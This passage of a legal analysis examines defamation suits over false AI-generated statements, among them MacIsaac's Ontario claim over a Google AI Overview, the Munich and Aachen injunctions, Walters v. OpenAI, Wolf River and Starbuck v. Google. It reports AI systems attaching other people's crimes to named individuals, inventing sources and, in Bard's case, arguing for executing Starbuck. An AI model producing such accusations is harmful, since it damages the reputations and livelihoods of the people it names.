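If MacIsaac had proved that one community member read the summary, Google would have been liable for some damages, but not necessarily for the lost concert. If the band council, the First Nation's elected leadership, had only heard about the summary from others, he would also have needed to show that its repetition was a natural and probable result of Google displaying it.

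*Pritchard v. Van Nes* (2016), a British Columbia decision, is a useful comparison. A woman implied on Facebook that her neighbour, a music teacher, was a paedophile, and one of her Facebook friends alerted his school's principal. The judge held the woman responsible for the friend's message too. A post inviting friends to react is perhaps more likely to spread than an answer to one person's search, but anyone who believes that a convicted sex offender is about to perform at a community event will almost certainly tell the organisers.

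Google could have blamed the council for acting without checking, since an original publisher is not responsible for every unreasonable reaction to its words. That argument would have been stronger if the council's reaction had been unusual, but many organisers would have cancelled, and Google itself promotes the summaries as a faster way to find information. MacIsaac would probably have won this point if he could show that the accusation reached the council in roughly the form Google had displayed. Google would not have been responsible for anything a community member had added.

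MacIsaac would have needed evidence of what people in the community told each other. The chief's message about MacIsaac's "past criminal convictions" was not a republication in law, because it repeated the accusation only to him.

### Reasons for adding a negligence claim

MacIsaac could have fallen back on his allegation of defective design if the court found that Google was not the publisher or that it had qualified privilege. He would have had to prove carelessness, but the allegation also made Google's testing and design choices relevant, so he could have asked for internal documents about them. Those documents might have supported his request for punitive damages.

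American legal writing may also have influenced the claim. Defamation plaintiffs in the United States typically have to prove at least negligence, and *Law Proofing the Future* argues that a model's creator is liable for defamation if a defective design led to the false statement. That argument is central in the United States but only an alternative argument in Ontario.

Canadian lawyers commonly believed that a plaintiff could not avoid the rules of defamation by presenting the same complaint as negligence. The Supreme Court considered that belief in *Young v. Bella* (2006), as Osborne describes in *Defamation and Negligence*. Wanda Young, a social work student at Memorial University of Newfoundland, had attached an abuser's first-person account to an essay on child sexual abuse. She had copied the account from a book without a proper footnote, and her professor suspected it was Young's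 own confession.

The university passed the suspicion to child welfare authorities without speaking to Young, who could have cleared it up. According to Foster (2006), in *Young v Bella*, the authorities blacklisted her and she had trouble finding work after she graduated. Her defamation claim failed, but she received about $840,000 for negligence. York University's *Young v Bella* (2007) explains that the Supreme Court upheld the jury's findings that the defendants had breached a duty of care and had no reasonable cause for their suspicions.

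MacIsaac could have relied heavily on this case. In both his case and this one, careless handling of a text made an innocent person look like a danger to children, and a simple check would have prevented it. He might even have been able to prove the carelessness, since Google knew that its summaries could misread web pages and could have required a second matching detail before attaching a conviction to a name.

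However, negligence also requires a duty of care, and the Supreme Court relied on Young's relationship with the university as its student. Google had no comparable relationship with MacIsaac, who was not its customer in this matter and had not asked it to write about him.

### The obstacle of *Maple Leaf Foods*

Google could have strengthened this objection with the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods Inc.* (2020). After a listeria outbreak at one of its plants, Maple Leaf recalled meat that it supplied exclusively to a chain of sandwich restaurants. The restaurants' owners sued for lost sales and damage to their reputation. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. *Supreme Court of Canada Clarifies Approach to Pure Economic Loss Claims* (Agarwal, Cameron and colleagues, 2020) defines it as lost profits, lost sales and reputational harm without any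 harm to a person or property.

Maple Leaf won by five judges to four. Canadian law has "no general right" to protection from such losses, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *The Duty of Care for Pure Economic Loss* (2020). Lenczner Slaght (2020) reports that the Ontario Court of Appeal had earlier reached the same result, reasoning that any duty Maple Leaf owed to the people who ate its meat did not extend to the restaurant owners' reputations. Google could have argued that any duty it owed to its users likewise did not extend to the reputations of the people they search for.

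McLennan Ross' *Supreme Court of Canada Revisits Pure Economic Loss* lists three recognised exceptions, and MacIsaac fits none of them well:

- **Negligent misrepresentation or performance of a service** normally protects someone who relied on the defendant. Sipekne'katik relied on the summary, but MacIsaac did not.
- **Negligent supply of shoddy goods or structures** mainly covers the cost of removing a danger from something the plaintiff owns, such as a building with unsafe walls.
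- **Relational economic loss** arises when the defendant damages somebody else's property, for example a bridge that the plaintiff's business depends on.

Wills's *Care for Chatbots* analyses who could sue after relying on a language model's answer. Even those users face several obstacles in Canadian negligence law. The litigator Meghan Bridges, in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *CBA National*, described an AI company's duty to a consumer with whom it has no contract as "the big unanswered question". MacIsaac was one step further removed from the company than those users, because he was harmed by an answer that someone else read.

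The narrow vote in the Maple Leaf case would not have helped MacIsaac much. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020), the four dissenting judges would have recognised a duty of care because Maple Leaf was the exclusive supplier under the restaurants' franchise agreement. MacIsaac had no such connection with Google. His fear of being attacked was not an economic loss, but negligence law compensates mental harm only when it is serious and lasting, and the press reports do not describe evidence of such harm.

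Google therefore had the much stronger position on negligence. *Young* shows that the claim was possible, but a judge would have had to recognise a new duty toward anyone a search engine might describe. If MacIsaac had won in defamation, the negligence claim would probably not have increased his compensation, because courts do not award damages twice for the same harm.

### How much a court might have awarded

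The leading Canadian case on damages for defamation is *Hill v. Church of Scientology of Toronto* (1995). In 1984, outside a Toronto courthouse, a lawyer for the church falsely accused Casey Hill, a government prosecutor, of misleading a judge and helping to open sealed documents. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's full award and refused to cap general damages.

MacIsaac asked for a similar total. Two other decisions give some idea of the range. *Leenen v. Canadian Broadcasting Corp.* (2000) involved a heart researcher who sued over a national television programme about a drug, and *Pritchard* involved the music teacher.

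| Case | General damages | Aggravated damages | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacIsaac's claim | C$500,000 | C$500,000 | C$500,000 |
| *Hill* | C$300,000 | C$500,000 | C$800,000 |
| *Leenen* | C$400,000 | C$350,000 | C$200,000 |
| *Pritchard* | C$50,000 | None | C$15,000 |

MacIsaac's request for general damages looks less extravagant once the award in *Hill* is adjusted for inflation. The jury awarded C$300,000 in 1991, which is roughly C$600,000 in 2026 dollars. Hill did not have to prove that he had lost work, and an accusation of sexual offences involving a child is at least as serious as one of professional misconduct. MacIsaac could also point to a cancelled concert, whereas many successful plaintiffs cannot show a specific loss.

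Google could have replied that MacIsaac had proved only one cancellation, that the organisers apologised within days, and that the false statements disappeared soon after he complained publicly. The Fader reported that he planned to reschedule the concert, so even that loss might have been temporary. National newspapers also reported his innocence to far more people than are known to have read the summary. Google might have added that his reputation was already mixed after years of controversy, but controversy over cannabis and stage behaviour has little to do with sexual offences.

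A judge would also have had to decide how much weight to give MacIsaac's distress. Canadian courts compensate people for distress, but the scholar Hilary Young argued in Canadian Lawyer in July 2026 that defamation law should refocus on reputation. Under her approach, a judge would presumably give more weight to the lost booking than to his fear on stage.

The C$500,000 in aggravated damages was much less realistic. Under *Hill*, the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant acted out of malice and that this made the injury worse. In that case, the Church of Scientology kept attacking Hill and repeated the libel the day after the verdict. MacIsaac could have argued that releasing software known to make mistakes was reckless, or that failing to apologise was callous. But no one at Google is known to have had him in mind when the summary appeared, and the company did not insist afterwards that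 the summary was true.

Punitive damages also looked unlikely. In *Whiten v. Pilot Insurance Co.* (2002), the Supreme Court held that they are for exceptional misconduct, must be proportionate, and should be added only if compensation is not enough to punish and deter. The insurer in that case had accused a family of burning down their own house, although the evidence pointed to an accident, and refused to pay in the hope of forcing a cheap settlement. The Court restored the jury's punitive award of C$1 million.

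Google's wealth would have helped MacIsaac argue that ordinary compensation could not deter it, but under *Whiten* a defendant's wealth does not justify punitive damages by itself. He would have needed internal evidence, such as a warning about namesakes that managers had ignored. In *A.B.*, Google had to pay C$1.5 million because it refused for years to remove a link that it knew led to a lie.

*Pritchard* is probably the closest comparison for the general damages. The Facebook posts in that case also concerned sexual danger to children and were online for only about a day. MacIsaac was better known than the teacher, and Google's summary stated as fact that he had convictions, while the posts only hinted at wrongdoing. On the public evidence, an award between C$75,000 and C$200,000, almost all of it general damages, seems more likely than C$1.5 million. This is a rough estimate, and a jury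 might have awarded much more. Under *Hill*, an appeal court reduces a jury's general damages only if the amount is shockingly high.

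## May 2026: a Munich court holds Google liable for an AI Overview

On 28 May 2026, less than four weeks after the Canadian press first reported MacIsaac's lawsuit, the Regional Court Munich I ordered Google to stop making a series of claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. The judgment in case 26 O 869/26, LG München I (2026), followed a hearing on 23 April. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, no German court had previously held Google directly responsible for defamatory text in an AI Overview.

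### A search for a shop and the word "scam"

The first publisher owns 12 imprints and runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. The second belongs to the first and sells books and magazines, mainly on technology and history, under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the business lured customers into subscription traps (paid subscriptions they did not know they were taking out), demanded money from people who had already paid, ignored letters and kept changing its name so that nobody could trace it. The overview ended with a warning to be extremely careful.

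A second summary, on 26 January, treated the shop and another company as the same business. It added that people had received unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many could not remember.

The publishers had no connection to that company or to another company named in both summaries. Both summaries linked to a law firm's article that warned about somebody else and did not mention the publishers. One of the two companies had a name similar to the shop's, which probably explains the mix-up, but the court did not investigate how the software had made it.

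The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, but on 10 February the search still produced similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. Before the judgment, the summary changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with the other company. Google's results for the two MacIsaacs included a similar warning by May.

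In defence of the text, Google produced reviews and forum posts in which the publishers' customers complained about subscriptions they had paid for and not received, unjustified payment reminders and poor customer service. Some of the summary's accusations therefore had a basis in these complaints, but Google produced nothing that connected the publishers to the other companies.

### The older rule for search engines

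German law lets the victim of a violation like this demand that the person responsible stop, even if that person wasn't careless. Lawyers call this person a *Störer*, literally a disturber. A direct Störer causes the violation, while an indirect one willingly contributes to it, for example by supporting someone else's actions.

In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treated search engines as indirect Störer ("interferers"). Suppose a blogger falsely accuses a dentist of fraud. Google may list the post until the dentist reports it, and even then it has to act only if the violation is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that people could not navigate the internet without search engines, and that a duty to vet every page would threaten the whole business. They added that a search engine usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it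 cannot easily check whether their claims are true.

The same court had taken a middle position on autocomplete in 2013. It held Google responsible in principle for its suggestions, because Google's own program had produced them, but required Google to check a suggestion only once it learned of a possible violation.

Google argued that an AI Overview is still a search result, and that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation. It said it could not know whether the publishers had links to the other companies. Under the 2018 rule, this would have been a reasonable defence.

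### Why the court did not apply it

PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarizes the court's written reasons as three arguments. One is that an AI Overview is written in its own words. The court noted that the summaries answered the question with "Yes" and arranged the material under headings that none of the linked pages used. In the first case, the summary ended with advice on what to do. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

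The court put most weight on the summaries making claims found in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The court thought that if Google had shown only ordinary results, the law firm's article would hardly have appeared, and certainly not as the leading source.

The remaining argument is that victims could otherwise be left without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the websites, because those websites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false summary that takes some work to disprove.

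The court also explained why the justifications for the 2018 rule do not apply to AI Overviews. People do not need AI Overviews to find things online, because they can use the ordinary links. Google can also check a summary without contacting any website, by comparing it with the pages it came from. Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but they offered no evidence for this.

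The own-words argument reaches further than the others. Some accusations, such as the one about unanswered letters, may have come from real reviews of the publishers. The court held Google responsible for these too, because Google had put them into new sentences not found in the reviews. On that reasoning, Google is responsible even for a faithful paraphrase of a false review, although it could have listed the same review with much less risk. A newspaper is also responsible for a rumour it repeats in its own words, so the result is not absurd, but it is a heavy burden for a feature that paraphrases billions of pages.

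The court said one might consider requiring Google to check a summary only after a complaint. It did not need to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It did reject the other half of the old rule, the limit to obvious violations.

### Links, hosts and opinions

Google argued that users could check the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI text without doing so. The court accepted that this might be true but held that the chance to check a false statement doesn't excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, since many people read a headline without opening the paper. The summaries were complete statements that readers could understand without clicking a link, and the court found no hint in them that they might be unreliable. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had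 to check every link.

That seems right about how people behave, given how rarely people in the Pew study clicked on a conventional result below a summary.

Google also relied on the European Union's Digital Services Act, which protects companies that host other people's content, such as a forum operator who does not know what a user has posted. The court held that the protection did not cover Google here because it was doing more than hosting. It added that even when the protection applies, the Act lets national courts order a service to stop a violation.

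Free speech was a harder question. In German law, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation usually gets no protection, but an opinion can be lawful even if it is harsh, unfair or badly argued. The court classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion because "dubious" is a judgement. The sentence might therefore have been lawful if a disappointed customer had written it.

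The summary's status as an opinion did not protect Google from liability, because the opinion rested largely on the supposed connection with the other companies, which was false, and because it came from an algorithm and did not express a conviction that anyone at Google had formed. The court therefore saw the summary mainly as part of Google's business and only secondarily, if at all, as a contribution to public debate. Google still had a right to free expression, but that right carried less weight against the publishers' reputation. An appeal court could disagree, because readers also have an interest in receiving criticism of a business, whoever or whatever composed it.

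Finally, Google argued that there was nothing left to forbid because its software no longer showed the text. The court disagreed because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and Google's own account of how the summaries vary meant it could not rule out their return.

### The order and its limits

The court prohibited eight claims about the first publisher and seven about the second, as presented in the summaries. Two further claims failed.

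| Claim in dispute | How the court classified it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Prohibited, because it rested on a false connection |
| Connected with the other companies | Fact | Prohibited, after a sworn statement that no connection existed |
| Lures customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Prohibited, because the reviews did not support it |
| Sends invoices after phone calls that never took place | Fact | Prohibited for the first publisher only |
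| Demands payment twice, switches names, withholds digital content, ignores customers | Fact | Prohibited, because Google could not show it was true |
| Works with a particular debt collector | Fact | Allowed, because the publishers had not shown it was false |
| Sells subscriptions and collects debts in a dubious way | Reader's own conclusion | Allowed, because the court found it in neither summary |

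The publishers lost on the allegation about the debt collector because they had the burden of proof. Someone who makes an allegation that seriously harms a reputation normally has to prove it. The court did not think that working with a debt collector was discreditable enough for that rule to apply, so the publishers had to disprove the allegation, and their sworn statement had not mentioned the debt collector.

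The ruling on the last claim looks like a mistake. LG München I (2026) reproduces the summaries as images, and the last sentence of the first one describes a known scam that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. That is almost exactly the claim the court said it could not find. This matters little in practice because the order already prohibits the broader accusation of dubious practices.

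Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The court can also order the company's managers detained for up to six months, with a maximum of two years in total. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and of each publisher's legal fees, and each publisher has to pay 10% of the court costs and of Google's legal fees.

Google asked the court to limit the order to Germany. The court refused, relying on the EU rules under which member states recognise one another's judgments. It did not claim that the order applied beyond the reach of those rules, so the order does not obviously affect what Google shows in Canada or the United States.

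The judgment is also only interim. In such proceedings, a court decides quickly, mostly on documents and sworn statements, and the applicant has to make the facts credible without fully proving them. No expert explained how AI Overviews work. The publishers did not ask for damages, which would normally have required them to show that Google acted intentionally or negligently. They also did not need to identify a customer who had read the summary and gone elsewhere. Other German courts may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

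### Google's reply and the appeal

Google told Reuters that the case "focuses on specific and narrow errors" and did not concern the basic way AI Overviews display web content, according to So's report. Google said it would appeal. A spokesperson told Deutsche Welle that the company invests heavily in the quality of the summaries (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

"Specific and narrow" fairly describes the false connection between the publishers and the other companies, but not the court's argument that AI Overviews are Google's own words, which applies to every AI Overview. If that part of the judgment survives, Google will have to answer for correct-looking summaries of unreliable pages as well as for mix-ups.

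Giovanni Vetrugno, who teaches private law at the Università Cattolica in Milan, drew a similar distinction in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026). He called the falsehood "ordinary enough" and was interested instead in the court's theory of liability, which he considered far from ordinary. The law firm SKW Schwarz reads the judgment as meaning that a provider is in principle liable as if it had written the content itself, if readers understand the output as the provider's own statement.

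A reasonable argument against going that far is that an author can usually decide not to publish a sentence, while Google learns what a particular summary contains only when somebody complains. The court left open the option of a duty to check after any complaint, which would take account of this without bringing back the requirement that the violation be obvious. The argument for the stricter rule is that Google chose to publish text that nobody had read, and only Google can check that text in advance.

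No appeal decision had become public by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Google appealed. A party normally has one month to appeal after receiving the full judgment, and PPC Land (2026) published an English translation in July, so the deadline had almost certainly passed. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the injunction as in force. An appeal could go no further than the Higher Regional Court of Munich, because the Federal Court of Justice does not hear appeals about interim injunctions. To get a ruling from that court, one side would have to pursue a full lawsuit.

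### Two later German cases

Within days of the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a case about AI Overviews and AI Mode. The two decisions have less to do with each other than Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests by presenting them as part of an emerging debate. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company from a perfume group objected under trademark and unfair-competition law to AI-generated text about imitations of its scents. kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II* reports that the court found no trademark infringement and rejected the unfair-competition claims because the company and Google were not competitors. Neither point would help Google against someone it had falsely called a criminal.

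A case in Aachen is much closer to MacIsaac's. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor who was a professor and head physician at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On 28 August, a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name and *Freistellung* (release from work duties). AI Mode displayed claims that his employer had released him from his duties, that he had a criminal conviction, and that he had been through several employment lawsuits. All three claims concerned another former university professor.

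The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. It did not change its position after a lawyer's letter on 15 September. On 24 September, less than four weeks after the colleague's warning, the Regional Court of Aachen prohibited three versions of the text in another interim order.

The court followed the Munich reasoning and held Google responsible for the answers because it provided the AI search. The court also relied on Google's refusal to act after two warnings. In the court's view, Google could easily have learned that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This test is doubtful because a language model may also agree with a false objection. But the doctor had given a sworn statement, and the judges already knew that the criminal case had been against somebody else.

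### Whether the reasoning fits MacIsaac's case

The publishers' case in Munich was similar to MacIsaac's. Google's software took real warnings about other companies and attached them to the publishers, and the court could not find that connection in any source. The convictions in MacIsaac's summary were also real but belonged to another man. As far as anyone has shown, no source connected MacIsaac with them, so the court's main argument applies to him too. The argument would fail if a website had confused the two men first and Google had repeated the error.

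The argument that an AI Overview is Google's own words also applies to MacIsaac's case, though perhaps with less force. The Munich summaries contained judgments about the publishers and advice to customers. The summary about MacIsaac seems to have been closer to a short biography, and some of its phrases about the convictions may have been copied from a court report. But Google's software still combined pages about two people into one life story, which an ordinary list of search results does not do.

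The Munich court's argument that victims would otherwise have no remedy only partly fits MacIsaac's case. He had no realistic claim against a newspaper that had correctly named the other man. But the court was worried about violations that are hard to recognise, and a false report of a conviction is among the easiest to disprove. Even under the 2018 rule, Google would probably have had to remove the summary once MacIsaac sent it proof, although, as with Quebec's rule on notice, that would have been too late to save the concert.

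The biggest difference between MacIsaac's case and the German ones is timing. The publishers and the doctor had each complained to Google before going to court, and neither German court had to decide whether Google is liable for a summary nobody has reported. MacIsaac's case would have raised that question, since nobody is known to have warned Google before Sipekne'katik cancelled.

An Ontario judge could still have used the Munich reasoning to decide whether Google was the publisher. The German remedy would have suited MacIsaac less well, because an order of that kind could have stopped Google from repeating the accusation, but he was suing over a booking he had already lost.

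## Lawsuits in the United States up to the Delaware ruling of July 2026

American judges had begun dealing with false AI text before the Munich court did. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list by the law professor Eugene Volokh, includes at least nine defamation claims over such text in US courts. American law protects speakers more than Ontario law does, so we can't predict from these cases how MacIsaac would have fared there. But they are the best guide to how Google defends itself against this kind of claim, since it never set out a defence in MacIsaac's case.

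### A reader who did not believe ChatGPT

*Walters v. OpenAI* was apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory text from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington State. After several attempts, he got a summary stating that the case was about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, and that the treasurer was Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* notes that the court filing did not mention him.

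Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes. He established within an hour and a half that the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

OpenAI first asked the Georgia court to dismiss the claim, but the court refused without explaining why, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The two sides then exchanged evidence. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

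Cason's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, partly because ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it could be inaccurate, as quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Her other two reasons were that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters had no damages to recover.

To establish fault, Walters had to prove actual malice because he was a public figure. This meant showing that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. Cason replied that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had "any way of knowing" that the text Riehl received would probably be false.

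*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge rejected automatic liability for every hallucination. Goldman also thought the judge had implied that a company that takes steps against hallucinations cannot have actual malice. That would go too far as a general rule, because a company could take many precautions and still ignore a letter telling it that its software was calling a particular man an embezzler, although Walters had no such letter to rely on.

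The finding about the reader is also of limited use to Google in a case like MacIsaac's, where people believed the accusation and acted on it.

### A solar company and its lost customers

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is much closer to MacIsaac's case. It concerns AI Overviews that linked the company to an accusation that seems to be about other businesses, and customers who acted on that accusation.

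Wolf River installs solar panels in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Wolf River's sales representatives noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had searched for the company on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River. The attorney general had sued other solar companies over similar practices, which probably explains the mistake.

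Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. It alleged that none of the numerous sources cited in Google's summaries contained the accusation. In one example, a customer contacted Wolf River on 5 March 2025 after reading that the company was facing a lawsuit for misleading homeowners about savings and hiding fees. The CEO told the customer that this was false, but the customer still cancelled a contract worth US$150,000. Even if the chief had asked MacIsaac about the convictions before cancelling, MacIsaac's denial might not have changed the decision.

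In a letter delivered with its lawsuit, Wolf River put its damages for 2024 at US$24.7 million. By June 2025, it was estimating a total of between US$110 million and US$210 million. The specific lost business it described was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it would need much more evidence to justify either figure.

A company sued in a state court can often move the case to a federal court if the parties come from different states and more than US$75,000 is at stake, but it must do so within 30 days of being able to tell that the case qualifies. Wolf River's letter with the larger numbers reached Google on 14 March, and Google did not act until 9 June, so Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to the state court in January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* explains that large companies tend to prefer federal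 courts, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases.

Bryan did not consider whether the summaries were defamatory, and no later ruling in the case appears to be public. Volokh thinks Wolf River has a much stronger claim than earlier plaintiffs because it can cite lost contracts and does not seem to be a public figure. A private plaintiff in the United States generally has to prove only negligence, so Wolf River could win by showing that Google was careless about what its software wrote, even if nobody at Google knew about the false summary.

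### The 22 statements about Robby Starbuck

On 24 July 2026, five days before MacIsaac withdrew his lawsuit, a Delaware judge issued the most detailed American ruling so far on false text from Google's AI. The plaintiff was Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. TechYes reports that Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser.

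Starbuck sued Google that October for US$15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. In his complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he accused the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years.

By Starbuck's account, the trouble began in December 2023 with Bard, Google's first chatbot built on a large language model. Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist and, when asked, argued in favour of executing him. He complained on the social network X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024, Google merged Bard into Gemini. Later that month, the employee wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. On 31 July and 12 August 2025, he sent two more complaints, which reached Google's legal department.

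The lawsuit concerns 22 later statements, which Judge Meghan Adams listed in her opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). The first came two days after the second letter to the legal department.

| Subject | Statements | Dates in 2025 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual offences or misconduct | 9 | 14 August to 9 October | Rape of a minor; accusations by at least eight women |
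| Other abuse, stalking or harassment | 4 | 14 to 19 August | Abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist; neglect reported by a nanny |
| A criminal record | 4 | 19 August to 17 October | A 2001 conviction for assault; shooting a man in the leg |
| The Capitol riot | 4 | 15 to 27 August | Involvement in the riot |
| Military service | 1 | 14 August | Falsely claiming to have served |

Starbuck alleged that the software had also invented the sources it gave for its accusations. Google did not argue that any of the 22 statements was true. Adams used the term "Google AI" for all of the company's AI products, so it is hard to tell from her opinion whether any of the statements appeared in an AI Overview.

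All of the statements in the table date from 2025, and Starbuck relied on the earlier Bard episode only as evidence that Google knew it had a problem. News coverage has sometimes confused the old statements with the new ones. On the day Starbuck sued, a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had "addressed in 2023". Claims Journal described the ruling as allowing a defamation claim over Bard.

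### What Delaware requires at the start of a case

Google had asked Adams to dismiss the case before either side had to produce evidence. On a motion like this, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in his favour, and considers whether he could win on those facts.

Delaware has a very low standard for letting a lawsuit proceed. The plaintiff's success has to be "reasonably conceivable", which Adams treated as meaning possible. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which is between possible and probable. Google argued that Delaware judges should apply a stricter standard to defamation claims to protect free speech, and cited two earlier decisions. Adams found that the language Google relied on came from federal cases, and that no Delaware court had definitively raised the standard.

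Google also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not rule on that question. She wrote that the motion did not require "a deep dive" into the new issues that AI raises, and she took no position on whether Starbuck's claim would ultimately succeed in what she called the "murky waters" of the law.

### Who read the statements

Adams first considered the objection that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. Starbuck had alleged that his children and colleagues received them. He had also described two people who approached him in 2025, a woman who asked whether the assault allegations were real and someone who believed he had joined the riot. Finally, he alleged that Google's own AI had produced output stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

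Google replied that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the software's output on this one point, after arguing throughout his complaint that it routinely produced false claims about him. Adams thought Google was asking her to draw an inference against the plaintiff. She reasoned that it was at least possible that the software kept track of its users, had counted correctly and had answered without improper manipulation. If millions of people had received something false about Starbuck, she could infer that some of them had received the 22 statements.

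The number is almost worthless as evidence, because a chatbot does not ordinarily have access to a record of what it has told other users and can invent a seven-digit figure as easily as any other false detail. Adams's reasoning holds only because she was asking what was possible. She acknowledged that Starbuck may find it hard to prove who received the statements, and his lawyer admitted at the hearing that tracing the two unnamed people was "probably our problem" at a later stage.

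Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate, according to *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). Starbuck's lawyer called that argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Google might have a good defense if Starbuck alone typed the questions and read the answers, because nobody else would have received the statements and there would have been no publication. Google's records, if it kept them, could settle whether anyone else received them.

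Google also relied on *Walters* and on its warnings to users. Adams answered that Cason had ruled on evidence of what one reader knew and which warnings he saw. In Starbuck's case she had no evidence of which warnings, if any, readers had seen, so she refused to accept Google's description of them. She added that a plaintiff in Delaware has to show only that a reader would have understood the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it.

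MacIsaac would have found it easier to show that someone else had seen the false statement. The First Nation had confirmed in writing that it cancelled the concert because of information from an AI-assisted search, so he did not need to rely on a chatbot's estimate of how many people had seen its output.

### Why actual malice is hard to prove against software

The actual malice rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 decision in which the US Supreme Court wanted to protect the press when it made honest mistakes about officials. The Court later extended the rule to public figures. Despite its name, the rule concerns what the defendant knew or suspected, so a publisher who hates the plaintiff can still win if it believed the story. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that applies to most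 civil claims.

When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. A plaintiff suing a newspaper can question the reporter and the editor. But the user is usually the first person to read a sentence from a chatbot or an AI Overview, so nobody at the company has had a chance to believe or doubt it. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the knowledge must be on Google's part, "not on the part of the AI", so a plaintiff can't meet the requirement by attributing knowledge to the model.

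Cason ruled in *Walters* that general knowledge of the software's mistakes was not enough to prove actual malice. That seems right under the *Sullivan* rule, because every company that offers a language model knows it makes mistakes. If that knowledge were enough, a public figure could prove actual malice over any false sentence the model produced, and the rule would protect nobody who used the technology.

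Once a plaintiff has told the company that a particular accusation is false, someone there knows it, and the company can no longer describe a repetition as an honest mistake. Starbuck's strongest allegation is therefore that Google's legal department had received two complaints before any of the 22 statements appeared.

Google objected that he had not disclosed what those complaints contained, that they went to lawyers rather than the people who run the AI, and that he had not explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams was not persuaded. She said the letters might have identified the same 22 accusations and reached the responsible people, who might then have done nothing. She also would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing the AI's output.

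The letters can't have quoted statements the software had not yet produced, so at most they described earlier versions of the same accusations. If they contained a denial of the Capitol riot claim, they would be strong evidence about the four times it appeared afterwards. They would be less useful for the shooting accusation, which is listed only in October, unless the software had produced it before. For a new accusation, Starbuck would have to argue that Google was reckless because it knew its software kept falsely accusing him of crimes.

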